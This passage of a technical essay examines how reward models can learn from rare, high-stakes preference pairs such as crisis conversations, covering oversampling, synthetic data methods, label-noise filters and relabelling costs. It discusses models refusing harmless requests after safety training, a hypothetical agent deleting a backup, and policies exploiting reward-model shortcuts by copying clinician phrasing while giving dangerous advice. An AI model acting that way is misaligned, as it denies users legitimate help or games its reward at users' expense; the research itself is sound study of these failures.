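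Suppose 5% of samples score no higher than a certain harmful response, and 30% score no higher than an acceptable one. The ratio of these percentages is 6, so with N at 4, the gap is 3 × log(6), or 5.4 points. If the developer doubles the number of mediocre responses between the two, the ratio rises to 11 and the gap to 7.2 points. With a larger gap, the reward model can make larger errors before it ranks the pair in the wrong order.

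Pukdee and colleagues made responses in a chosen range of scores more or less common before forming the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reward model accuracy improved most when they upsampled responses around the 15th percentile. Upsampling around the 85th percentile reduced accuracy substantially, as did removing low-scoring responses. These results, averaged over ten runs, fit the idea that a developer who keeps only polished responses removes the examples that a reward model needs to recognise harm.

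The same approach gave different results on other data. For school mathematics, accuracy improved with fewer middling responses, and for general requests it fell with more responses from the middle or upper part of the range. A developer would therefore have to choose the range separately for safety data.

Upsampling low-scoring responses also requires scoring the responses beforehand. If the scorer rates deleting the backup highly, this method will not add more deletions. Because these deletions are so rare, the developer has to find some before upsampling them.

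Pukdee and colleagues also found that a larger N helps most when labels are scarce, as they usually are for crises. On a general dataset, 2,048 pairs with N at 16 produced the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N at 2. The smaller set needed a quarter of the labels but twice the generated text. However, an existing reward model picked the best response in that experiment. A clinician would have to read 16 replies for each pair instead of two, so the saving in expert time would be smaller than the saving in labels.

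They did not test how the reward model affected a policy. The most important experiment here would be to oversample rare, high-stakes clusters in a general preference dataset, train a reward model on the result, and measure the behavior of a policy trained with that reward model. Published studies of this kind are hard to find.

### Why weights can fade during training

A weight may also lose its effect if training continues for long enough. Byrd and Lipton reported this in 2019 for neural network classifiers, not reward models. The effect could also arise in reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss has the same mathematical form as the loss of a binary classifier.

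When a reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is approximately e^(−gap). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−gap) = e^(−(gap − log w))

A weight of 900 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log(900), or 6.8 points, from the pair's score gap. If ordinary pairs have a gap of 3 points, the rare pair has to reach a gap of 9.8, more than three times as large, before training pushes on both equally hard. If training continues until the ordinary pairs have a gap of 100, the rare pair has to reach 106.8, which is only 7% more. By then, the reward model fits every pair with near certainty, and the weights have little influence on how it judges new pairs.

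The argument assumes that the network can fit all the pairs at once. If it can't, the weights still determine which pairs it fits. They also still matter if something limits the gaps, such as early stopping or a penalty on large parameters.

Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes, so fading weights may be less of a problem than for classifiers trained over many passes. Heavy oversampling could bring the problem back. Under equal sampling in the three-cluster example, the reward model trains on each common pair less than once on average but on each of the 100 rare pairs 333 times. It would probably fit the rare pairs almost perfectly early on, and most later repeats would have little effect.

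### What repetition can't add

Even with a well-chosen weight, the developer still has only 100 conversations. Suppose that in 90 of them, the preferred reply includes a helpline number and the rejected one doesn't. The reward model may learn to reward the number itself, and would then give a high score to a cold reply with a number pasted at the end. Showing the model the 100 pairs 24 or 333 times strengthens that association but adds no new examples of bad replies that include the number.

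Survey statisticians measure the precision lost to unequal weights by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The result is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with about the same precision. For the three clusters, square-root weights reduce 100,000 pairs to the equivalent of about 56,000. Inverse-frequency weights reduce them to about 890, because so much of the total weight falls on 100 pairs. A reward model isn't an average, so these figures don't predict its accuracy, but they indicate how heavily the result would depend on a few conversations.

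Jian and Yang reach a related conclusion for direct preference training. Their method, TPO, is designed for three kinds of change between training and use. It gives more weight to groups with high loss, as group robust optimisation does. It also shifts prompt embeddings slightly in a direction that increases the loss, and adds a penalty in case people's preferences differ from those in the data. They report that TPO matches or beats standard direct preference training on several kinds of unfamiliar data.

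They also prove a limit on how far the fitted parameters can be from the best ones for a simplified type of policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of examples in the smallest group. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many examples, so a group of 100 pairs would have to grow to 1,600 distinct pairs. Drawing the same 100 pairs 16 times leaves n at 100, and altering their embeddings produces only close variations on conversations the developer already has.

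## When there are too few examples to repeat, can new ones be made?

A developer with only 100 crisis conversations can pay people to write more. Meta did this on a large scale for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. Meta's developers regarded safety as a long-tail problem, because the trouble comes from a few very specific cases, and they looked for those cases before users ran into them.

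### Asking people to write the missing cases

Meta gave its annotators two lists. One covered kinds of risk: crime, hateful or harmful activities (including self-harm and eating disorders), and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. The other covered ways of phrasing a request that might cause a model to make mistakes, such as role play, misspellings and false premises. Annotators wrote prompts they expected to provoke an unsafe response, compared several of the model's responses and marked the safest.

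Meta used these comparisons to train a separate reward model for safety. This made everyday pairs much less likely to outweigh the safety pairs, but within the safety data, common harms such as insults can still outweigh rare ones.

Meta also tested how much safety data helped. It trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, average safety scores rose and the very low scores gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed the same. But Meta varied the policy's training data, not the reward model's, and it scored the models with its own reward models, so the test would not have revealed any kind of harm that the safety reward model misjudged.

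More than 350 people also tried to provoke failures in repeated rounds, and Meta used their conversations in later training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts they found that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour, so one person would still find one about every two hours.

Two years later, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with its work on conversations about mental health. They wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's responses or rated their safety. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, called taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad responses look like.

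OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Area | Estimated fall in undesired responses in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians | Desired responses in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

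The columns aren't directly comparable because the traffic estimates and automated tests compare the new GPT-5 with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The clinicians rated about 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and their ratings are probably the most independent evidence. The automated tests score responses using the same taxonomies that guided training, so some of the improvement may reflect a closer fit to OpenAI's definitions.

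All of these figures also reflect more than a reward model. OpenAI sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis hotlines, which could have contributed to the fall measured in real traffic. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether the clinicians' responses went into preference pairs, or how many there were.

### Using the reward model to find its own mistakes

Human writers are expensive and may not guess where a particular reward model goes wrong. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to find responses it misjudges.

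To produce a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy that follows the preferences in the data. At each step, the policy proposes several likely next tokens (words or word fragments). The reward model scores the unfinished response with each candidate added, and REFORM favours a token that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. The finished response should still be good because every candidate comes from a policy that follows the preferences. To produce a bad response with a high score, REFORM instead uses a policy trained on flipped labels and favours tokens that raise the score.

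REFORM keeps a new response only if it exposes a mistake by the reward model, meaning a good response that scores below the original bad one or a bad response that scores above the original good one. The developer then adds these pairs, with the correct labels, to the original data and trains a new reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with 7-billion-parameter reward models on two datasets about harmful responses, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. They generated variants for only 5% of the pairs. The new reward models generally lost less accuracy when the researchers made test responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. Capitalising the harmful words was a slight exception.

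On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test had 512 pairs, so the larger drop is nine pairs and could easily be chance. An AI judge rated policies trained with the new reward model on the second dataset as slightly less harmful. The evidence therefore supports better resistance to certain changes in wording, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered pairs, but it does not bear on unfamiliar kinds of emergency.

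REFORM's method of choosing pairs also works against rare cases. Pathmanathan and Huang picked the 5% with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found such pairs especially influential. The reward model already ranks these pairs correctly by a wide margin. If it prefers the wrong reply in a pair about a crisis, that pair has a loss above 0.693 and would not be chosen.

A developer could instead start from crisis pairs, regardless of their loss, but would then depend on the policy to respond well in a crisis. If the policy tends to encourage the sleepless user with the business plan, REFORM might label an encouraging reply as good and train the reward model to score it higher. Pathmanathan and Huang used their generated responses without human labels. They suggest that another round of human annotation could improve the responses, and this check seems essential for crisis conversations.

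### Changing the rule instead of the response

In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) keep real conversations and generate new safety rules for them. Their reward model takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, so the same response can receive different scores under different rules. One conversation can therefore be paired with a lenient rule and a strict one to make a training pair, in which the response should score as safer under the lenient rule.

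To build these pairs, a language model first lists specific violations within a broad category, such as "severed body parts" under violence. The model orders the list by repeatedly picking the most severe violation that remains. It then writes a series of rules, each forbidding the most severe violations down to some point and allowing the rest.

Language models don't always follow such instructions, so Jiang and colleagues check each pair of rules with a classifier. They keep a pair only if they can be 95% confident that more than 95% of the conversations that violate the lenient rule also violate the strict one.

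This check is hard to pass for rare harms. Even if every conversation that violates the lenient rule also violates the strict one, the lower confidence limit is 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of those conversations. The limit exceeds 0.95 only when n is at least 59, so a harm with 20 recorded conversations could never produce an accepted pair. Jiang and colleagues sampled up to 200 violating conversations per category from one dataset and up to 100 from another, which is enough for many broad categories.

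Jiang and colleagues also inspected 100 accepted pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85% of them. Despite some wrong labels, adding the severity-ordered data raised the reward model's accuracy from 66.1% to 76.6% on pairs from an existing safety dataset, and from 58.3% to 76.2% on new severity-ordered pairs. However, they acknowledge that the same process generated the new test pairs and the training data.

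The ordering gives a reward model some information about severity that a plain "safe" or "unsafe" label leaves out. But the method can only reorder harms that occur in its conversations, so rewriting the rules won't produce an example of an agent deleting a backup if none of the conversations contains one.

### When style gives the answer away

A reward model can learn the wrong thing from made-up pairs even when their labels are correct. Suppose a clinician writes every good response in a set of crisis pairs, and a small language model writes every bad one. The reward model can then rank all the pairs correctly by recognising the clinician's prose, without learning anything about crises.

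Once the reward model can use style as a shortcut, the Bradley–Terry loss does little to correct it. For each pair, the loss gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.0067 when they are 5 points apart. If style alone produces a 5-point gap, the gradient falls to about 1/75 of its value at equal scores, so the pair can teach the model little else. During reinforcement learning, both good and bad responses come from the policy and sound much alike, so the shortcut no longer separates them. The policy may also earn a higher score by copying the clinician's phrasing while still giving dangerous advice.

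NVIDIA tried to avoid such shortcuts in the predecessor of Nemotron-Cascade 2, described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, but the paper reports that this was unsuccessful, without giving figures or a reason. They then took bad responses from a stronger language model and good ones from a weaker model, so that polished writing would not always indicate the better answer.

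Instead, they had a language model rewrite the original prompt to be slightly off-topic, and the stronger model answered the rewritten version. That answer reads well, because the model answered as well as it could, but it is a poor answer to the original prompt. The two models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, so their styles were probably similar, though a reward model might still learn to tell them apart.

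The same method might work for crises. If a developer removes the part about sleep from the sleepless user's message, a strong model may well write a fluent reply that enthusiastically supports the business. Pairing that reply with the full message would give a realistic example of the dangerous response. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, and a clinician would still need to check that the result is harmful.

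Larger reward models may also rely less on style. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones tended to give more weight to a response's style than to its overall quality. The largest scored 93.92 on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 90.54 for the smallest.

A model can also use the wording of prompts as a shortcut. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained language models directly on example answers, with no reward model. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to comply with harmful requests phrased as instructions than models whose safety examples were phrased as instructions. Invented crises therefore need to vary in how people write as well as in what has happened to them.

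### Rubrics and the scarcest good responses

Rubrics are meant to let a reward model learn from other models' responses without learning their style. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on a different kind of rare example, the excellent responses that the starting policy seldom produces. Stronger models can supply them, but adding 5,000 responses from other sources to 5,000 of the policy's own didn't help a Bradley–Terry reward model guide the policy. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million samples, which is too much to collect in most specialised subjects.

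In this method, one language model writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and another applies it to the responses. A criterion such as "mentions that urgent imaging is required" depends on what the response recommends, so fluent prose alone shouldn't satisfy it.

The method refines the rubric by scoring a pool of responses and prompting a language model to identify how the top two differ. It turns the answer into new or revised criteria, then repeats the process. The imaging criterion came from one such comparison, after two strong responses about a patient with serious symptoms had tied.

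Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with this method against a stronger version of the same model on medical prompts. A policy trained with rubrics written from the prompt alone won 21.7% of comparisons, while one trained with rubrics refined over four rounds using strong and varied responses won 34.4%. The model that wrote the rubrics also judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with expert-written criteria, rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351. Performance also took longer to decline during extended training.

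### Does this carry over to harmful responses?

Zhang and colleagues focus on excellent responses because they prove that errors among the top-scoring responses matter most. In their analysis, a response's true quality is its rank among the starting policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the reward model's scores have the same range. As in the formula given earlier for the best policy, λ is the strength of optimisation. Their result implies these averages for the trained policy:

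| The reward model's mistake | Average true quality, λ = 10 | Average true quality, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the order of the worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the order of the best 10% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Swaps the worst 1% with the best 1% | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Zhang and colleagues study mistakes like those in the second and third rows. The last row applies their formula to a mistake more relevant here, in which harmful responses get the highest scores. With λ at 100, the policy would give one of the worst 1% of responses about 63% of the time.

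So the theorem also applies to harmful responses if the reward model scores them highly. It matters little whether the reward model can tell which of two low-scoring responses is worse, because the policy will seldom produce either. But the reward model must first learn to rank harmful responses at the bottom, and for that it needs examples of harmful responses that look attractive. The analysis also leaves out stakes, because it counts a last-place response the same whether that response is dull or could lead to someone's death.

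Zhang and colleagues' method of building rubrics carries over less well to high-stakes cases. Two excellent replies to a person in crisis will both avoid encouraging a delusion, so comparing them is unlikely to produce a criterion against it. In Zhang and colleagues' medical rubrics, new penalties and prohibitions came somewhat more often from comparing middling responses than from comparing strong ones (56.5% against 43.5%). For high-stakes cases, it would make more sense to compare an excellent reply with a harmful one that the current rubric scores almost as highly, but they didn't test that.

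### What extra safety data costs

New safety examples can make a model less harmful, but they can also make it refuse too much. In their main experiment, Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal, to 20,000 general ones. Harmfulness fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000.

With 2,000, however, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" These prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

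Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If nearly every example with the word "shoot" ends in a refusal, the model learns to refuse when it sees the word. The obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts of this kind with helpful answers. In reward model data, pairs that reject a needless refusal, like those made for Nemotron 3 Nano, serve the same purpose.

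Meta found the same trade-off with Llama 2. The model wrongly refused more prompts as Meta added safety data, but even with all the data it refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that Meta had written to sound unsafe. A rate of 0.05% would still mean 500 needless refusals per million ordinary requests. That is several times the number of messages per million that OpenAI estimated show signs of psychosis or mania in ChatGPT.

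More recently, Jiang and colleagues tested whether their reward model could recognise harmless requests. They turned each prompt into a response that began by agreeing to it, then asked whether that response was unsafe. On XSTest, the reward model had an F1 score of 94.1%, compared with 90.5% for the general-purpose language model it was trained from. On OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, the scores were 83.1% and 63.0%. A reward model trained on a large amount of safety data can therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than the model it started from, though this test doesn't measure how often a policy refuses.

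They also trained policies to follow five sets of rules, using either their reward model or the original language model to score safety. With one training method, the two kinds of policy were about equally safe, and the ones trained with their reward model were more helpful under four of the five sets. With REINFORCE++, an online reinforcement learning method, the policies trained with their reward model were more helpful but less safe under all five. Under the rules for a language-learning product, for example, the average helpfulness score rose from 3.04 to 4.71, while the safety score fell from 0.931 to 0.825.

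Jiang and colleagues count this as an improvement because their overall measure combines safety and helpfulness, and they think the more cautious policies refused too much. They may well be right for language lessons. But their measure doesn't give extra weight to rare disasters, so a developer whose product reaches people in crisis would need to know which responses became less safe before making the same trade-off.

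## How can a rare case be told from a wrong label?

Giving rare pairs more weight also gives more weight to any wrong labels among them, so a developer would like to remove those first. Most methods for finding wrong labels look for pairs with a high loss, because a label that contradicts thousands of similar ones produces a high loss. But a correct label on a kind of case the reward model has rarely seen in training does too. A developer can't tell from the loss alone whether the annotator clicked the wrong button or the reward model has learned too little about crises.

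Suppose 5% of the labels in 100,000 preference pairs are wrong, and 100 of the pairs concern a crisis. A developer filters out the 5,000 pairs with the highest loss, and 60 of the crisis pairs are among them. The filter has removed 5% of the data but 60% of the crisis pairs. Someone who checks 100 of the dropped pairs at random will find about one crisis pair. Most of the others will probably be real mistakes, so the checker may well conclude that the filter works.

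Oversampling, by contrast, repeats the wrong labels along with the correct ones. If 25 of the 100 crisis labels are wrong and each pair appears 24 times, the reward model trains on a wrong label 600 times. Once it has memorised those labels, their loss is close to zero, and a search for high losses will no longer find them. A developer who plans to oversample should therefore check the labels first.

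### How many labels are wrong?

Preference data has no correct answers to check labels against, so researchers estimate the error rate from how often annotators disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers and 72.6% among OpenAI's annotators. If two people are each right with probability a and make errors independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 63% then implies that each is right about 75% of the time, and 72.6% implies about 84%.

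On that reading, 16% to 25% of labels are wrong. The calculation counts every disagreement as an error, although careful people can disagree because they hold different views. It also misses any error that both people make.

Other estimates compare the labels with a reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For about 25% of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had been trained on those labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found the same for 26% of the pairs, using a single, smaller reward model. Djuhera and colleagues scored five other datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs.

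A reward model can disagree with a label that is right, so these figures measure how many labels are in dispute. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where their reward model agreed with the label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those where the reward model disagreed with it both times. Many of the disputed labels therefore look wrong, but some may be right.

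None of these estimates gives a separate error rate for rare, high-stakes pairs. The rate could be higher for these pairs because annotators have less practice with them.

Reward models seem to tolerate a lot of label noise on average. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a random 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. But if a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave an accuracy of 55%, barely better than guessing.

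Shen and colleagues found that label noise mostly moved the predicted probabilities towards 50% without changing which response scored higher. This holds when many pairs cover the same distinction, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. With 30% of labels wrong at random, the chance that wrong labels form the majority is about 2% in a group of 25 pairs, 16% in a group of five, and 30% for a single pair. An average over a whole dataset mostly reflects the large groups.

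### Letting several reward models vote

Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response, averaged over their ten reward models. In one pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap is −5.86, and the label is almost certainly wrong. The average gap is 0.0027 for a pair with two nearly identical questions about a running routine, and 9.16 for a pair in which the annotator preferred a refusal to reveal a singer's home address.

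GPT-4's labels on separate validation data fit this ordering. They matched the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. Reward models trained only on the lowest-ranked training pairs did worse than guessing, but reversing the labels made the pairs useful.

Wang and colleagues then trained a policy after reversing the labels of the lowest 10%. In comparisons evaluated with GPT-4, it beat a policy based on ordinary reward model training 66% of the time on harmlessness and lost 10% of the time. On helpfulness, it won and lost equally often. The method therefore appears to reduce common kinds of harmful response.

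Reversing labels could still be dangerous for rare cases. If GPT-4 is right, reversing the 500 lowest-ranked validation labels would correct 418 of them and corrupt 82, and the 82 could easily include correct crisis labels. All ten models learned from the same pairs, in different orders, so all ten may have learned from everyday conversations that cheerful replies are better. Averaging across the models would not remove a mistake they all share, though it does remove much of the chance variation between them. In the study-advice pair, the ten gaps had a standard deviation of 0.75, so their average has a standard error of only about 0.24.

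When the vote is wrong, reversing a label does more damage than deleting it, because the reward model then trains on a pair in which the cheerful reply to a suicidal user is labeled better.

Wang and colleagues found that the ten models' scores varied most at both ends of the ranking, on the strongest preferences and on the likely errors. Disagreement among the models therefore doesn't identify the rare cases either.

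A gentler treatment is label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% with something like 90%. If α is the probability assigned to the rejected response, the loss is lowest at

score gap = log((1 − α) / α)

With α at 0.1, smoothing would limit the gap to 2.2 points in the earlier example with three options, where one wrong label produced an infinite gap. The wrong option would still score highest, but the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy could then limit the damage.

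Wang and colleagues combined smoothing with a term that requires a larger gap where the ten models measured a stronger preference. The resulting policy won 69% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 7%, about the same as with reversed labels. Smoothing seems safer for rare pairs because it doesn't reverse any labels.

### Filters that keep the clearest pairs

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) discards comparisons in which neither response is clearly preferred. A single label is far less informative for these comparisons. If 60% of people would prefer one response, a single annotator picks the other 40% of the time, compared with only 5% of the time if 95% would prefer it.

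Lin and colleagues train a first reward model on all the data and calculate the absolute difference between its two scores for each pair. They then train a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences. With a Llama 2 policy, GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to the dataset's chosen responses in 89.8% of cases when the reward model was trained on the top 60% of pairs, compared with 80.1% when it was trained on all of them. They chose the best percentage for each method after seeing the results, which probably overstates the filter's benefit a little, but the filter also helped with two other policies.

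The filter uses the absolute difference, so it doesn't check whether the reward model's preference matches the label. A pair like the one about studying for a test, which has a gap of −5.86, would pass and keep its wrong label. A correctly labeled crisis pair would also pass if the reward model strongly preferred the rejected response.

Crisis pairs are at risk of being filtered out when the reward model gives the two replies similar scores. Sometimes the replies are about equally good, but similar scores can also mean that the reward model hasn't learned to tell them apart. A filter that keeps 60% of the data might then keep only 20 of 100 crisis pairs, and those 20 would be the ones whose replies the reward model already scored far apart.

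In Lin and colleagues' control with the Llama 2 policy, a reward model trained on a random 40% of the data did as well as one trained on all of it (80.5% against 80.1%). A random sample of that size would discard about 60 of 100 crisis pairs, and that loss would be hard to detect from an overall score.

They also saw performance fall once the filter kept less than 50–60% of the pairs. They think the model learned an oversimplified version of people's preferences from the remaining data. This would be expected if the filter had removed unusual cases, though they didn't test that.

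Djuhera and colleagues show how a filter can change the mixture of tasks. They kept a pair from their five collections only if the prompt was well written and not very easy, and the independent reward model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. For most collections, the preferred response also had to score above the 25th percentile. This last condition would remove a crisis pair in which both replies were poor, even if the annotator had correctly preferred the less dangerous one.

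The filtered mixture contained 28.5% requests for information and 5.8% reasoning tasks. TuluDPO, the largest source, contained 48.6% and 19.0%, although the paper elsewhere gives its share of information requests as 38%. Djuhera and colleagues noticed that the filtered mixture did worse on some benchmarks, counted the categories, and put examples back. The last 3,000 examples they restored had prompts of only average quality, but adding them raised a Llama model's average score over 14 benchmarks from 55.36 to 56.04. The researchers trained their models directly on preferences, without a reward model.

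They could repair the mixture because their benchmarks covered the skills that suffered, but those benchmarks don't cover crises. A developer can at least count the crisis pairs before and after each filter, and can set the filter separately for each cluster. Lin and colleagues similarly kept the ratio of helpfulness pairs to harmlessness pairs constant. With only 100 crisis pairs, it seems better to exempt them from automatic filtering and have people check them.

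### Labels that soften during training

Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which changes labels gradually and doesn't discard any pairs. Every label starts at 1 for the preferred response. After each pass through the data, the method updates it:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × the reward model's current probability

In the experiments with language models, β was 0.7. If the reward model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9, the label falls to 0.93 after one pass and 0.91 after two. If the probability is still 0.5 because the model has learned almost nothing about the pair, the label falls to 0.65 and then to 0.55, so the next pass has much less effect on how the model scores that pair.

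The analysis behind the method gives each response its own score. The more often annotators have compared two responses, the faster the two scores move in training, while all the labels soften at the same rate. For a frequent comparison, the scores reach the right gap before the label has changed much. For a rare one, the label drifts to 50% before the scores have moved, and the responses stay close to their starting scores. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process settles only when the label is 50% and the scores are equal, so training has to stop before it also erases what it learned from the frequent comparisons.

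In a small simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, a policy trained with these softened labels reached the best available reward, while one based on standard training did not. Zhu and colleagues ran the simulation with only one random seed.

Ignoring a rare comparison protects the policy when the label is wrong and many other comparisons support a good alternative. Suppose an annotator carelessly marks a strange reply to a recipe request as the better one. If the reward model ignores that label, the strange reply's score hardly changes. Thousands of other comparisons have raised the scores of ordinary good replies, so training doesn't push the policy toward the strange one.

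Ignoring a rare label is harmful when the label is right. Suppose the agent that deletes a backup once in 10,000 disk clean-ups splits its other runs evenly between good clean-ups, which score 0.5, and mediocre ones, which score −0.5. If the reward model ignores the single comparison that marks the deletion as bad, the deletion's score stays at 0. With λ, the strength of optimisation, at 1, the deletion still occurs about once in 11,000 runs after training. If the reward model had learned to score the deletion at −5, it would occur about once in 1.7 million runs.

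When the prompt itself is rare, annotators have seldom compared any of the responses to it. The reward model therefore gives those responses roughly equal scores, and the policy goes on responding as it did before reinforcement learning. That may be acceptable if the starting policy handles crises well, but if it mishandles 5% of them, it will continue to mishandle about 5%.

A neural reward model may not stay neutral, though, because what it learns from common pairs also affects rare ones. Suppose training on everyday conversations has led it to give the careful reply in a crisis pair a probability of only 0.2. One update then lowers the label from 1 to 0.44, and a second lowers it to 0.27. The label now favours the cheerful reply, so the method has reversed a correct label. It is unclear how often this happens.

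### Signals other than a high loss

The same conflict arises in image classification. A common way to handle noisy data is to treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled. Wei and colleagues reported in 2021 that this fails for rare classes, because the network can't separate their correct labels from their wrong ones. They instead measured how far the network's internal representation of each image lay from the typical one for its class.

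A preference label doesn't name a class, so this method would have to be adapted. A developer could subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, and average these differences over all the crisis pairs. A pair whose difference points the opposite way from the average would be worth rechecking. Only crisis pairs are compared, so thousands of recipe requests wouldn't affect the average. But the method would fail if most of the crisis labels were wrong, or if very different crises called for different replies.

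Maini and colleagues proposed another signal in 2022. They train a network on half of the data, continue training on the other half alone, and record when the network starts to get each example from the first half wrong. It tends to forget mislabelled examples quickly, because similar examples in the second half have correct labels that contradict them. It forgets rare examples more slowly, because the second half contains few related examples. With preference data, this may work well for an unusual topic such as lute tuning. It could work badly for a pair about a crisis, where the right reply is less cheerful than the replies ordinary pairs reward, because those pairs would contradict the correct label just as they would contradict a wrong one.

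Tests of either method on rare preference pairs are hard to find. Wang and colleagues tried "traditional noise learning methods" on preference data, without naming them, and judged them unsuitable because such methods usually assume that every example is equally likely to have a wrong label.

Work on robots that learn from human demonstrations suggests a way to choose weights when some groups are noisier than others. In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) propose estimating the best performance a policy could reach on each behaviour and using that to rebalance the data. One earlier method compares the loss with that of a reference policy trained on the original data. They point out that this method fails when a small share of the demonstrations is poor, because it doesn't learn a good reference policy.

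The same idea applies to preference pairs. Suppose one response is clearly better in every pair, and some labels are wrong at random. If 25% of a group's labels are wrong, the average loss on new pairs from that group can't fall below 0.56. If 5% are wrong, the minimum is 0.20. A noisy group with a loss of 0.60 is therefore within 0.04 of its minimum, while a cleaner group with a loss of 0.50 could still improve by 0.30. Weighting by loss alone would favour the noisy group. But to estimate each group's minimum, the developer has to know roughly how noisy the group is, and the most direct way to find out is to have people relabel some of the pairs.

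### What it costs to ask again

Relabelling takes more work when the developer doesn't know which pairs are high-stakes. Collecting five labels for each of the 5,000 highest-loss pairs in the opening example would take 25,000 judgements, or more than 400 hours at one minute each. If a classifier or a clustering method has found the 100 crisis pairs, collecting five labels for each would take 500 judgements, or a little over eight hours.

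Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three are right is

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

With five annotators, the majority label is correct with probability 0.90, so the 100 pairs would contain about 10 wrong labels instead of 25. The developer can get the same result with about 377 judgements on average by stopping work on each pair once three annotators agree.

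Measuring how evenly people are split between two responses takes many more labels than finding out which one the majority prefers. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating, to within 10 percentage points, the share of people who prefer one response takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, when the true share is between 30% and 70% and the required confidence is between 75% and 95%. They consider that unaffordable for a whole dataset. For 100 crisis pairs, it would take 2,800 to 9,700 labels, which a large developer could pay for but would rarely need.

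The bigger weakness is the assumption that annotators err independently. Suppose 20 of the 100 crisis pairs contain a slang reference to self-harm that most annotators don't recognise, so each is right only 15% of the time on those pairs. On the other 80, each is right 90% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 75%, but extra labels now help much less:

| Labels per pair | Judgements for 100 pairs | Correct majority if errors are independent | Correct majority if most annotators miss the slang |
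|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 300 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 500 | 90% | 80% |
| 7 | 700 | 93% | 80% |

More labels from the same group would not raise the last column above 80%, because the vote would still be wrong on nearly all the slang pairs. Agreement among the annotators wouldn't expose the problem either. On any one of those pairs, there is a 44% chance that all five annotators choose the wrong response, which makes the label look as reliable as possible.

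It would be better to spend some of the money on different annotators. If a clinician who works with young people recognises the slang and is right 90% of the time across all 100 pairs, one label per pair from the clinician is more accurate than seven from the original group. That takes 100 judgements instead of 700, so it would be cheaper as long as the clinician costs less than seven times as much per judgement.

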